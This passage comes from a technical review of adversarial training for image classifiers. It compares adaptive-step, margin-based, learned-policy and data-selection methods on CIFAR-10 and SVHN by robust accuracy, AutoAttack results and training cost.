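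With a radius of 8/255, α_max is 16/255, and the formula reaches this maximum whenever v is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, the dataset that most of this research uses, the step size stayed at the maximum for nearly the whole run, so adapting it made almost no difference. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue microscope images, the step size kept changing, and SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the step-size rule, PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. They mention Nie and colleagues' reinforcement learning method as earlier work on adaptive step sizes but did not test it.

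## What the combined method did to training time and robustness

Nie and colleagues trained networks with the combined method on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They compared these with networks from ordinary training, free adversarial training, FGSM with gradient alignment, PGD-10 training and, on CIFAR-10 only, MMA. They measured accuracy on unaltered test images and under PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps. They did not measure training time.

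### Results on CIFAR-10

In the table, "combined" is the method of Nie and colleagues, with the largest perturbation it allows, ε_max.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment, 8/255 | 81.80% | 50.83% | 49.04% | 48.14% |
| Free, 8/255 | 84.09% | 49.06% | 49.04% | 47.12% |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 80.86% | 52.05% | 51.16% | 50.74% |
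| MMA, 12/255 | 88.59% | 49.05% | 46.32% | 45.10% |
| MMA, labelled 20/255 | 84.36% | 54.94% | 52.87% | 51.69% |
| Combined, 8/255 | 87.52% | 50.86% | 46.60% | 44.03% |
| Combined, 10/255 | 85.80% | 55.73% | 52.09% | 49.78% |

(Free training and gradient alignment have the same PGD-20 figure, which for free training is almost identical to the PGD-10 figure. This may be a copying error.)

With ε_max at 10/255, the combined method's clean accuracy was almost five points higher than that of PGD-10 training. It was also 3.7 points more robust under PGD-10, but one point less robust under PGD-50.

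The fairest comparison in the table is between the combined method and FGSM with gradient alignment, both at 8/255. Each uses one attack gradient and the same kind of penalty, so the main difference is the search. The search raised clean accuracy by 5.7 points, left accuracy under PGD-10 unchanged and lowered accuracy under PGD-50 by 4.1 points. This trade-off is expected when training on examples weaker than the worst case.

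Raising ε_max to 10/255 reversed the drop in robustness. Accuracy under PGD-50 rose by 5.8 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7. Raising ε_max only affects images that the search would otherwise move further than 8/255, and the method trains on these at the full allowed size, as plain FGSM would. Much of the added robustness therefore probably came from images on which the search made no difference, or from the higher penalty weight introduced at the same time.

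The fixed-radius methods all trained at 8/255, but a larger training radius can help them too. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a large network with PGD and always tested it at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.8% with a training radius of 8/255 and 51.8% with 9.6/255. This one-point gain would not explain all of the combined method's improvement, but it is as large as the difference between the combined method and PGD-10 training under PGD-50.

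The PGD-10 network also seems to be a weak baseline. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, trained ResNet-18 with PGD and got 84.1% clean accuracy and 52.7% under PGD-20. The combined method beats that network by only 1.7 points in clean accuracy and trails it by 0.6 points under PGD-20, where it led the PGD-10 network by 0.9. Fakorede and colleagues trained for 110 epochs instead of 40, so their network took more computation. Still, a good part of the combined method's five-point lead in clean accuracy may come from the baseline's training schedule.

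### Results on SVHN

On the house numbers, the combined method kept its lead in clean accuracy but was clearly less robust than PGD-10 training.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.00% | 1.37% | 0.67% | 0.50% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment, 8/255 | 91.13% | 52.93% | 49.70% | 47.95% |
| Free, 8/255 | 82.43% | 43.16% | 41.18% | 40.14% |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 91.31% | 59.77% | 57.97% | 57.20% |
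| Combined, 8/255 | 94.40% | 55.14% | 48.60% | 43.37% |
| Combined, 10/255 | 93.96% | 56.45% | 49.65% | 45.46% |

At 10/255, the combined method was 3.3 points behind PGD-10 training under the PGD-10 attack and 11.7 points behind under PGD-50. It was 3.5 points ahead of FGSM with gradient alignment under PGD-10, level with it under PGD-20, and 2.5 points behind it under PGD-50. Gradient alignment needs neither a search nor a policy, so on this dataset the combined method's extra computation improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

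#### The training failure

These results come from a second attempt. In the first, Nie and colleagues used a constant perturbation size from the start, and training got stuck early for the combined method, free adversarial training and FGSM with gradient alignment. Only PGD-10 training was unaffected. The other three ended at about 23% accuracy, while always predicting "1", the most common digit, would give about 20%.

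They solved the problem by raising ε_max gradually over the first five of the 20 epochs. For free adversarial training, they used five epochs of ordinary training instead.

It is surprising that the combined method's search did not adapt well enough to replace a schedule. Early in training, most images are close to the boundary or already past it, so a search that stops at the boundary should produce small perturbations without one. The cause may be the misclassified images, which are the majority at first. MMA trains on these unaltered, but the pseudocode of Nie and colleagues runs the search on every image in the batch and always takes a step before checking the result, so it may push a misclassified image even further past the boundary. They did not investigate the cause.

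### From 10 attack steps to 50

A longer PGD attack at the same radius usually finds more adversarial examples. If accuracy hardly changes between 10 and 50 steps, the shorter attack had already found nearly everything that PGD can find. A large fall means that it had stopped too soon. These are the falls in percentage points:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 10 to 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 20 to 50 steps | SVHN, 10 to 20 steps | SVHN, 20 to 50 steps |
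|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Combined, 10/255 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

When the attack increased from 10 to 50 steps, the combined method's accuracy fell by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.0 on SVHN, compared with 1.3 and 2.6 for PGD-10 training. The combined method's accuracy was still falling noticeably after 20 steps, so an attack with more than 50 steps would probably reduce it further.

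This also explains why a longer attack can reverse the ranking of two methods. An attack can fail on an image because the network is robust there or because the attack missed an adversarial example that exists. A weak attack therefore overstates the robustness of a network whose adversarial examples are hard to find. Suppose network A is robust on 48% of images and network B on 50%. If a short attack misses adversarial examples on another 8% of images for A and 2% for B, the measured accuracies are 56% and 52%. If a longer attack misses only 2% and 1%, they are 50% and 51%, which puts B ahead. These numbers are invented but close to the CIFAR-10 results.

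#### Why the short attack might miss so much

A network is hard for PGD to attack when its gradients are very small or point in unhelpful directions, a problem known as gradient masking. Training can produce it by accident. Gowal and colleagues found a clear case when they changed the loss that PGD uses to make the training examples. They replaced cross-entropy with the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct one. The new network had higher accuracy than the original under a 40-step PGD attack (54.7% against 53.9%), but lower accuracy under a stronger set of attacks (48.8% against 50.8%).

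That loss is closely related to the confidence gap, but Nie and colleagues use the gap only to decide how far to move. They take the direction from the cross-entropy loss.

Two features of their training seem more likely to matter. Each training example lies along a single gradient direction, while PGD can change direction at every step, and a longer attack has more chances to do so. They also train only on altered images, without MMA's additional training on clean ones, which Ding and colleagues had found makes a network harder for PGD to attack.

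The attack settings could have contributed. Nie and colleagues don't state the step size, and if the steps were small, ten might not have been enough to cross the allowed range. But the same attack would then have been too weak against the other networks as well, and the PGD-10 network lost only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.

### Forty epochs against 50,000

Nie and colleagues conclude that their method takes less computation than MMA, partly because it converges in 40 epochs while MMA needs 50,000. The MMA figure is a mistake, because Ding and colleagues trained for 50,000 weight updates, not epochs. Each update used 128 images, so training used 6.4 million images in total, or about 142 epochs on their 45,000 training images. MMA therefore trained for about 3.6 times as many epochs as Nie and colleagues' method, not 1,250 times as many.

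Ding and colleagues did not show that MMA needs the 142 epochs (50,000 updates) they used. They tried 80,000 updates and saw no improvement, but they report no run with fewer than 50,000. The combined method's 40 epochs depend on a learning rate that rises and then falls. This schedule would be just as easy to use with MMA, and it worked well for PGD-7 in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

The counting rule gives a rough idea of the actual difference:

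| Training | Epochs | Images, millions | Units per image | Total units, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, without policy retraining | 40 | 2.0 | 18 to 30 | 36 to 60 |
| PGD-10 on the same schedule | 40 | 2.0 | 33 | 66 |
| MMA on the same schedule | 40 | 2.0 | about 37 | 74 |
| MMA as published | 142 | 6.4 | about 37 | 237 |

(The figure for MMA assumes that the network classifies 80% of the training images correctly.)

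As published, MMA takes four to nearly seven times as many units as the combined method. Each pass also takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic, because Ding and colleagues used a different network. On the same schedule and network, MMA would take 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation as the combined method. So Nie and colleagues are probably right that their training run took less computation than MMA's, but most of the reduction comes from their shorter schedule.

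The saving over PGD-10 training is less certain. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, each unit took about 4.3 seconds per epoch. At that rate, 40 epochs would take 52 to 86 minutes with the combined method and 95 minutes with PGD-10 training. The combined method's figure excludes the time spent training the policy, retraining it and waiting for the slowest search in each batch. If the rest took 86 minutes, nine minutes spent on these would cancel the saving. Measured training times would settle the question, but Nie and colleagues report neither these nor the hardware they used.

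### Which MMA networks did they test?

One of the two MMA rows in the CIFAR-10 table has the wrong label. Ding and colleagues published these results for MMA networks with different thresholds on the margin:

| Threshold | Clean | White-box PGD at 8/255 | With transfer attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.62% | 43.42% |
| 20/255 | 86.56% | 48.74% | 46.89% |
| 32/255 | 84.36% | 50.20% | 47.18% |

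White-box attacks use the gradients of the network under attack. In this test each image faced ten white-box PGD attacks of 100 steps.

The row that Nie and colleagues label 20/255 has a clean accuracy of 84.36%, the same as the 32/255 network. Ding and colleagues also trained a second 20/255 network from a different random start, but its clean accuracy was 85.87%, so it doesn't match that row either.

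The clean accuracy in the 12/255 row also matches to two decimals. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce two exact matches, so Nie and colleagues probably downloaded the published networks and attacked them. Their attack results support this, because their PGD-50 figure for the 12/255 network is about 1.5 points above Ding and colleagues' white-box figure, and the same is true of the other network if it is the 32/255 one. A slightly weaker attack at the same radius would produce such a difference. This also suggests that Nie and colleagues attacked at 8/255, which they do not state.

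If so, they never ran MMA training themselves and could not have measured its training time. The comparison also mixes two network designs. The MMA networks are WideResNet-28-4, with 28 layers that are four times as wide as in the basic version, while the others are ResNet-18.

The true 20/255 MMA network would have been a closer match for the combined method. Its clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher than the combined method's at 10/255. If its PGD-50 accuracy were also 1.5 points above the published white-box figure, it would be about 50.2%, compared with 49.8% for the combined method. MMA would then be slightly ahead on both measures, though the two would be practically tied under PGD-50.

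### MMA under AutoAttack

Nie and colleagues tested their method only with PGD. Of the methods with published AutoAttack results, MMA is the most similar to theirs, and it does considerably worse against AutoAttack than against PGD.

Croce and Hein tested two networks that Ding and colleagues also tested: the 32/255 MMA network and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. All these results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

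| Attacks | MMA | PGD training | Lead of MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 50.20% | 44.70% | 5.5 |
| White-box PGD and transfer attacks | 47.18% | 44.68% | 2.5 |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% | −2.6 |

The robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network hardly changes with stronger attacks, while MMA loses almost nine points and its lead.

More PGD steps would not have revealed this. Croce and Hein attacked the MMA network with two versions of their improved PGD, each with a different loss, and both left its accuracy at about 50%. These attacks were untargeted, so they tried to cause any misclassification. Targeted attacks, each aimed at one of the nine wrong classes, together reduced accuracy to 41.7%. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, targeting changed accuracy by less than two points. On the MMA network, untargeted attacks evidently tend to push inputs toward a wrong class that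 they fail to reach, even though another one is within range.

A common check for gradient masking would have missed the problem too. If gradients are misleading, a gradient-free attack should do better than a gradient-based one, but the gradient-free Square Attack left the MMA network at 55.5% accuracy. Ding and colleagues had run a similar check on 100 test images with another gradient-free attack, which found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

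It is hard to say how much of this applies to the combined method. MMA's accuracy was 8.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under untargeted PGD, while the network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 0.7 points. Losses of that size would reduce the combined method's 49.8% on CIFAR-10 to between 41% and 49%. The top of this range is unlikely, given the large drop in accuracy between 10 and 50 steps.

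#### The claim in the 2024 paper

Fakorede and colleagues write that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training under strong attacks such as AutoAttack. Their footnote refers to their own experiment, not to earlier work. They used WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, and averaged the results over three runs. This table puts their MMA results beside those they give elsewhere for standard PGD training:

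| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 44.52% |

Clean accuracy is nearly equal, so the robustness results can be compared directly. MMA's accuracy is one point higher under PGD-20 but 7.4 points lower under AutoAttack.

Fakorede and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they trained MMA with their own learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which may not suit it. This could explain why MMA is further behind in their results than in Croce and Hein's. But unsuitable settings can't be the whole explanation, because Croce and Hein also found MMA behind when they attacked the network that Ding and colleagues had trained.

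*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* keeps full-strength examples but gives images near the boundary more weight. In the same experiment, its accuracy fell from 60.8% under PGD-20 to 42.3% under AutoAttack. A focus on the boundary can therefore inflate PGD results even when the training examples are at full strength.

An individual radius for each image does not have to cause this. The method of Fakorede and colleagues sets the radius from the confidence gap on the unaltered image:

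εᵢ = (8/255) · e^(α · gap)

With α set to 0.58 for standard PGD training on CIFAR-10, the radius runs from about 4.5/255 for a confidently misclassified image to 14.3/255 for a confidently correct one. The network trained this way reached 54.2% under AutoAttack, 2.2 points more than standard training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Unlike MMA, which stops at the boundary, this method uses larger perturbations on images that are already safe. Given what Gowal and colleagues found, some of the gain may simply come from the larger average radius.

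### What a fair test would hold equal

The published results do not show whether the combined method is better than the alternatives when all use the same amount of computation. A direct test would not be hard to design.

All methods should use the same network, data, hardware and total training time. Giving them equal numbers of epochs instead would favour methods with slow epochs. By the pass counts above, PGD-10 training could complete 22 to 36 epochs in the time the combined method needs for 40. The total should include the time spent training the policy at the start, retraining it when needed, and tuning the penalty weight.

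The learning-rate schedule should be chosen separately for each method, within the time limit. Otherwise, time saved by the schedule would again be attributed to the search.

#### Clean accuracy

Clean and robust accuracy should be compared together, because any method can trade one for the other by changing its training radius. In Ding and colleagues' tests, PGD training at 4/255 gave 90.4% clean accuracy and 33.5% robust accuracy against attacks at 8/255. Training at 8/255 gave 85.1% clean accuracy and 46.5% robust accuracy against the same attacks. A straight line between these points suggests that PGD training with 87.5% clean accuracy would have about 41% robust accuracy.

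At 8/255, the combined method had that clean accuracy and 44.0% accuracy under PGD-50. This is the best sign in the results that it might offer a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than shrinking a fixed radius. But the networks and attacks were different, and a drop under AutoAttack as large as MMA's would more than erase the advantage. Training every method at several radii would show which has the highest robust accuracy at each level of clean accuracy.

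#### Repeated runs

A single run of each method is not enough to separate methods that differ by one point. Gowal and colleagues trained the same network ten times with PGD, and the standard deviation was 0.23 points for robust accuracy and 1.20 for clean accuracy. MMA may vary more, since Ding and colleagues' two 32/255 networks differed by 1.2 points in robust accuracy at 8/255. If that spread is typical, detecting a one-point difference with reasonable confidence would take about six runs of each method.

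Choosing which weights to evaluate also needs care, because robust accuracy can peak before training ends. Gowal and colleagues kept the weights that did best under PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images, then ran stronger attacks on the full test set. They caution that using a weak attack is risky even for selecting weights. If a method's PGD results are inflated, this selection could favour the weights that are hardest for the weak attack to break over the most robust ones.

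#### The final attack

The final measurement should use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes as a popular benchmark for its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. That paper used 1,024 images per network, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points when accuracy is near 50%. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images reduces the standard error to 0.5 points.

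With the settings of Croce and Hein, AutoAttack takes more than 10,000 units of computation for an image that survives all four of its attacks, compared with 150 for PGD-50. If half of the test images survive, one evaluation takes over 50 million units, about as much as a whole training run with the combined method. The targeted version of PGD alone would do as a first check, since it takes roughly a quarter of the computation and came within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack result on the MMA network.

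#### Separating the parts

The test should also include versions of the combined method with one part changed:

- bisection up to ε_max in place of the policy
- no search, with every image perturbed by ε_max
- no gradient-alignment penalty
- clean images added to the training loss, as in MMA

Replacing the policy with bisection would show whether reinforcement learning saves any time once the policy's training time is included. Neither table reports a run at 10/255 without the search. Such a run would show whether the robustness at that setting comes from fitting the perturbation to each image or just from the larger radius.

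## Learned policies that choose the whole attack

Nie and colleagues' policy sets only the length of each step, and its reward depends on how quickly the search reaches the decision boundary. Other researchers have trained networks to choose more of the attack, such as its radius, its number of steps or the perturbation itself. They aim to make the classifier more robust, whether or not the altered images end up near the boundary.

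### LAS-AT

PGD training normally uses the same three settings for every image: the radius, the number of steps and the step size. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, trained a second network to choose them for each image separately. (LAS stands for learnable attack strategy.) Training works as follows:

1. The strategy network, a ResNet-18, takes the unaltered image and gives a probability to each option for each setting. The radius can be 3 to 15 brightness levels, the step size 1 to 6 levels, and the number of steps 3 to 15.
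2. The program draws one option for each setting at random, using these probabilities, and runs PGD.
3. The classifier trains on the altered image.
4. From time to time, the program scores the attacks and adjusts the strategy network to make high-scoring attacks more likely.

The two networks play a game. In its simplest form, the classifier's weights w change to lower the loss on the altered images, and the strategy network's weights θ change to raise it:

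minimise over w [ max over θ of the average of L(w, x + δₐ, y) ], with a drawn from p(a | x, θ)

Here a is the chosen combination of settings and δₐ is the perturbation that PGD finds with them. This formula maximises over the weights of a network used for all images, rather than over the perturbation of each image as in Mądry and colleagues' formula.

The strategy network's only input is the image, so it can adapt to changes in the classifier only when its own weights change.

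#### Scoring an attack with a trial update

A high loss does not prove that an attack is good for training. A radius of 15 levels will nearly always cause a higher loss than a radius of 8, but training on it may damage clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues therefore added two terms that measure what the attack does to the classifier. The program updates a copy of the classifier once, using the altered images. It then attacks the copy with a standard PGD-10 attack at 8/255 and measures the loss, and it also measures the copy's loss on the unaltered image. With the published weights, the score is

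S = L(w, x_adv) − 2 · L(ŵ, x_ref) − 4 · L(ŵ, x)

where ŵ are the copy's weights, x_adv is the image altered by the chosen attack and x_ref the one altered by the standard attack.

A single update changes a classifier only slightly, so the last two terms probably vary much less between attacks than the first. This fits the results of Jia and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 reached 49.06% accuracy under AutoAttack with the first term alone and 49.89% with all three, while clean accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. The strategy network used the whole range of radii early in training, but by the end it mostly chose a few large ones.

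#### Why the number of steps calls for REINFORCE

Training the strategy network in the ordinary way would require calculating how the score changes with each of the network's weights. This calculation needs a derivative at every stage between the weights and the score, but the number of PGD steps has no derivative because it must be a whole number.

REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the problem because it needs a slope only for the probabilities. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

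∇ Σₐ p(a) · S(a) = Σₐ p(a) · S(a) · ∇ log p(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the attacks that the strategy network would draw. The program can therefore estimate it by drawing one attack per image, running that attack, and multiplying its score by the gradient of its log-probability. The attack can be any procedure that produces a score.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the network gives equal probability to five steps and ten steps, which score 2 and 3. The true gradient for the network's preference for five steps is −0.25, so the preference should fall. If the program draws five steps, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which has the wrong sign. If it draws ten, the estimate is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. The two estimates average −0.25.

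Subtracting the mean score of 2.5 first would give −0.25 in both cases. Such a baseline is a standard remedy, but the published formula has none. The omission could matter because the two added terms shift the score by an amount that varies between images and depends little on the attack.

Jia and colleagues also prove that their training converges, but the proof assumes that the score is strongly concave in the strategy network's weights, meaning it has a single, clearly curved peak. This assumption is very unlikely to hold for a ResNet-18.

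#### How often to update the strategy network

Updating the strategy network is expensive, since each update needs the trial update and another PGD-10 attack. Jia and colleagues tested several intervals k with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | PGD-10 accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.15% | 261 |
| LAS-AT, k = 1 | 53.71% | 1,378 |
| LAS-AT, k = 10 | 53.89% | 432 |
| LAS-AT, k = 20 | 53.53% | 418 |
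| LAS-AT, k = 40 | 54.29% | 365 |
| LAS-AT, k = 60 | 53.85% | 333 |

(They describe k as the number of strategy updates per classifier update. The times show that it must be the reverse, since training gets faster as k grows.)

They chose k = 40, which takes 40% longer than PGD training. Its 1.1-point lead is probably slightly inflated, because accuracy varies with k in no clear pattern and they picked the best value. The lead averages 0.7 points across the five settings.

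The training times are within about 10% of 330 + 1,050/k minutes. So even if the strategy network were never updated, training would take about a quarter longer than with PGD. Running the network on each image adds only about 1 unit to the 33 of PGD-10 training. Most of the extra time probably comes from attacks of up to 15 steps, since a batch takes as long as its slowest image.

#### Results under AutoAttack

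Jia and colleagues also combined LAS-AT with other training methods, including adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the classifier's weights as well as the images. These are their results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.17% | 54.88% | 51.69% |
| LAS-AT | 86.23% | 56.12% | 53.58% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 57.92% | 53.90% |
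| LAS-AT with AWP | 87.74% | 59.79% | 55.52% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 87.97% | 48.79% | 47.48% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 86.30% | 58.74% | 40.30% |

LAS-AT beats PGD training by 1.2 points under PGD-50 and by 1.9 under AutoAttack. Since the lead is larger under AutoAttack, it does not come from gradients that mislead PGD. The two methods that concentrate on the boundary do worse. Friendly adversarial training has the highest clean accuracy but is 4.2 points less robust than PGD training under AutoAttack, and the robust accuracy of geometry-aware reweighting again falls sharply under AutoAttack.

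LAS-AT gained 1.2 points over PGD training on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. The gain was smaller against a stronger competitor, the best model Gowal and colleagues trained without additional data. With a much larger network on CIFAR-10, LAS-AT with AWP reached 57.61%, compared with 57.20% for that model.

It is unclear how much of this comes from choosing settings for each image, because some of it may come from training at radii above 8/255. Jia and colleagues' LAS-AT did outperform random search and two automatic tuning methods over the same range of settings. A more direct control would give every image in a batch the average radius that LAS-AT used at that stage of training, as Kim and colleagues did to test their own method.

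### An attacker trained with ordinary gradients

In *A2*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) built an attacker that chooses each step separately. It uses the loss gradient at the current image to choose the type of step and its size. The seven types include FGSM, versions with momentum, random noise and no movement, and the size is a weighted mix of five values. The radius stays at 8/255. The attacker can stop early by choosing not to move, but this saves no time because the training loop still computes a gradient at every step.

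Xu and colleagues train the attacker only to raise the classifier's loss. It also has to make discrete choices, but they train it with Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE. This technique adds random noise to each option's score and passes the results through a very steep softmax. One option nearly always gets almost all the weight, but the weights still change smoothly with the scores, so ordinary gradients can pass through.

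A method therefore doesn't need REINFORCE just because its choices are discrete. LAS-AT could in principle treat the number of steps in the same way, as a series of choices between moving and stopping. REINFORCE is simpler to apply because it doesn't require the rest of the attack to have usable gradients.

Updating the attacker's weights after every batch takes one forward and one backward pass through the attacker. On WideResNet-34, generating ten-step attacks took 158 seconds with A2 and 147 with PGD. In full training with AWP, an epoch took 5% longer with A2, at 970 seconds instead of 920.

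Against fixed robust networks, ten steps of A2 with a large maximum step size left accuracy 0.5 to 1.1 points lower than ten steps of PGD. Twenty steps of A2 lowered accuracy very slightly more than 100 steps of PGD. Xu and colleagues describe this as a stronger attack for a fifth of the computation, but that excludes training the attacker, which took 10 to 20 epochs to produce reliable attacks.

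On CIFAR-10, A2 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 54.04% to 54.86% with AWP, and from 53.08% to 55.03% with TRADES, a loss that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and altered images. LAS-AT raised it by 1.6 points with AWP and 0.8 points with TRADES. On these figures, the two methods are about equally useful, but A2 adds far less training time.

The comparison with plain PGD training is less reliable. Xu and colleagues report an improvement from 47.04% to 48.36%, but both figures are well below the 51.69% that Jia and colleagues got from PGD on the same type of network. The baseline's clean accuracy of 87.30% and FGSM accuracy of 56.10% match figures that other papers quote for Mądry and colleagues' published network, but Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for that network under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues may have combined results from different sources for this baseline.

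### An attacker that outputs the perturbation

PGD's repeated gradients still take the most computation in both LAS-AT and A2. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaces most of them with a convolutional network that outputs the whole perturbation. The network's last layer keeps every pixel's change within the radius. The perturbation varies smoothly with its weights, so ordinary gradients are enough to train the network. Each batch updates the attack network to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it.

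The attacker's input strongly affected the classifier's robustness. When the attacker received only the image, the classifier trained against it had 0.01% accuracy under PGD-20. When the attacker also received the gradient at the unaltered image, accuracy was 51.2%. Accuracy reached 54.3% with a version of the attacker that computes a second gradient after its first change and then adjusts the perturbation.

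The first successful version, with one gradient, fell to 47.7% accuracy under a 100-step attack, a warning sign similar to the one in Nie and colleagues' results. The two-gradient version fell only to 52.1%. Jiang and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 figure for PGD training, 47.0% under PGD-20, from earlier work. On CIFAR-100 they trained the PGD baseline themselves, and it got 22.1% under the 100-step attack, compared with 26.7% for their one-gradient version and 29.8% for their two-gradient version. They did not test with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published later.

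Unlike LAS-AT and A2, this method shortens training. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 seconds with PGD-10, 805 with the two-gradient attacker and 618 with the one-gradient attacker. The one-gradient attacker still takes 5.8 times as long as ordinary training, which took 107 seconds per epoch. That is equivalent to about 17 units per image, compared with 6 for random-start FGSM, which also uses one attack gradient.

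Much of the difference must come from running and training the attacker. A smaller attacker reduced the time to 480 seconds, but training became less stable, and robust accuracy under another gradient-based attack fell from 53.5% to 42.7%.

An attacker can be small, however. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* uses a recurrent network with 120 weights. The network carries a small memory from one step to the next. It runs separately for each pixel, with the same weights, taking that pixel's gradient as input and outputting the pixel's next change.

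Training with this ten-step attacker raised the lowest accuracy across a set of attacks from 45.1% to 46.0% on a wide ResNet, and from 52.7% to 54.1% when combined with TRADES. The set did not include AutoAttack. The attacker uses each gradient better but still needs ten, so it can't save much time over PGD-10.

### More recent policies

*ASTrA* later extended the idea to self-supervised adversarial training, where the classifier learns from unlabeled images. It uses a strategy network to set PGD's parameters. As with LAS-AT, the purpose is to fit the attack to each image and to the current stage of training.

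*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) addresses robustness to several kinds of alteration, such as blur and small pixel changes. In each training iteration, the program picks one type of attack and receives a reward for the overall improvement in robustness. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns their rewards by trying them. Here the rewards change as the classifier trains, and training against one type of attack can weaken the classifier against another. Choosing once per iteration requires far fewer decisions than choosing for every image.

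Reinforcement learning is also useful for attacking a finished classifier, but that task allows much more computation per image. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes a method that trains its policy during the attack and never uses the classifier's gradients. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it fooled one of the most robust published networks as often as PGD did, but it used up to 10,000 evaluations per image, which would be far too slow for adversarial training.

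### Rewards for speed and rewards for robustness

The main practical differences are in what the policy controls and what its training rewards:

| Method | Policy's output | What earns a reward | Policy update | Time compared with PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Length of the next step | Reaching the target band quickly | When the hit rate drops below 90% | Not measured |
| LAS-AT | Radius, number of steps, step size | High loss, then low losses after a trial update | Every 40 batches | 40% longer |
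| A2 | Type and size of each step | High loss | Every batch | 5% longer, with AWP |
| Jiang and colleagues | The whole perturbation | High loss | Every batch | 39% to 53% shorter |

Nie and colleagues' reward doesn't measure robustness. A policy could hit the target band on its first try every time while the classifier learned very little from the examples. The method therefore depends on near-boundary training being the right choice, because the policy cannot learn that a different perturbation would be better.

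The score in LAS-AT, by contrast, does not penalize computation, so a 15-step attack ranks above a three-step one even if it scores only slightly higher. The reward in A2 doesn't either, but A2 uses a fixed number of steps.

Jiang and colleagues' attacker is the only one in the table with a measured reduction in training time. However, NuAT saved slightly more time in Pan and Yao's benchmark, has AutoAttack results and needs no attacker network. If slightly longer training is acceptable, A2 has the better ratio of added robustness to added time.

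A reward could also cover both goals. Subtracting a small penalty from LAS-AT's score for every PGD step would favour short attacks wherever longer ones add little. REINFORCE would need no other change, since it only requires a numerical reward for each attack. The penalty should depend on the longest attack in each batch. It might be simpler to choose one number of steps for the whole batch and let the strategy network set only the radius and step size for each image.

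## Searching for fewer examples, or for none

The learned policies still attack every training image. Selective adversarial training attacks only some of the images in each batch and trains on the others unaltered. Another way to save computation is to replace the search with a formula that calculates each image's radius from the class probabilities of a single forward pass.

### Attacking a quarter of each batch

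In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) run PGD-10 on a quarter of the images in each batch and try two ways of choosing those images.

Margin selection favours images that seem close to the decision boundary. It judges this by the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Each image gets the weight

w = 1 / (|logit margin| + c)

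where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program draws images at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights. For four images with logit margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 8, the chances of being drawn first are about 55%, 28%, 14% and 3%. Because the formula uses the absolute value, an image that the network gets badly wrong also has a low chance.

Gradient matching favours images with a strong influence on the next weight update. For each image, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The image's weight is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the batch average, or zero if the cosine is negative. The separate gradients are awkward to compute because an ordinary backward pass gives only the combined gradient for the batch. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so separate gradients for 128 images contain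 about 1.4 billion numbers.

During a two-epoch warm-up, the program picks images at random. The training loss is the average loss over the attacked images plus a weighted average loss over all the unaltered images. The second average already requires a forward pass on every unaltered image, so computing the logit margins takes almost no extra computation.

By the counting rule, margin selection takes about 11 units per image: 7.5 for the attacks, 0.75 for training on the attacked images and 3 for training on the unaltered ones. PGD-10 training takes 33, so margin selection should cut the time by two thirds. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues measured 199 minutes for margin selection and 256 for PGD-10 training, a 22% reduction, which they describe as nearly twofold.

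### Two tests of margin selection

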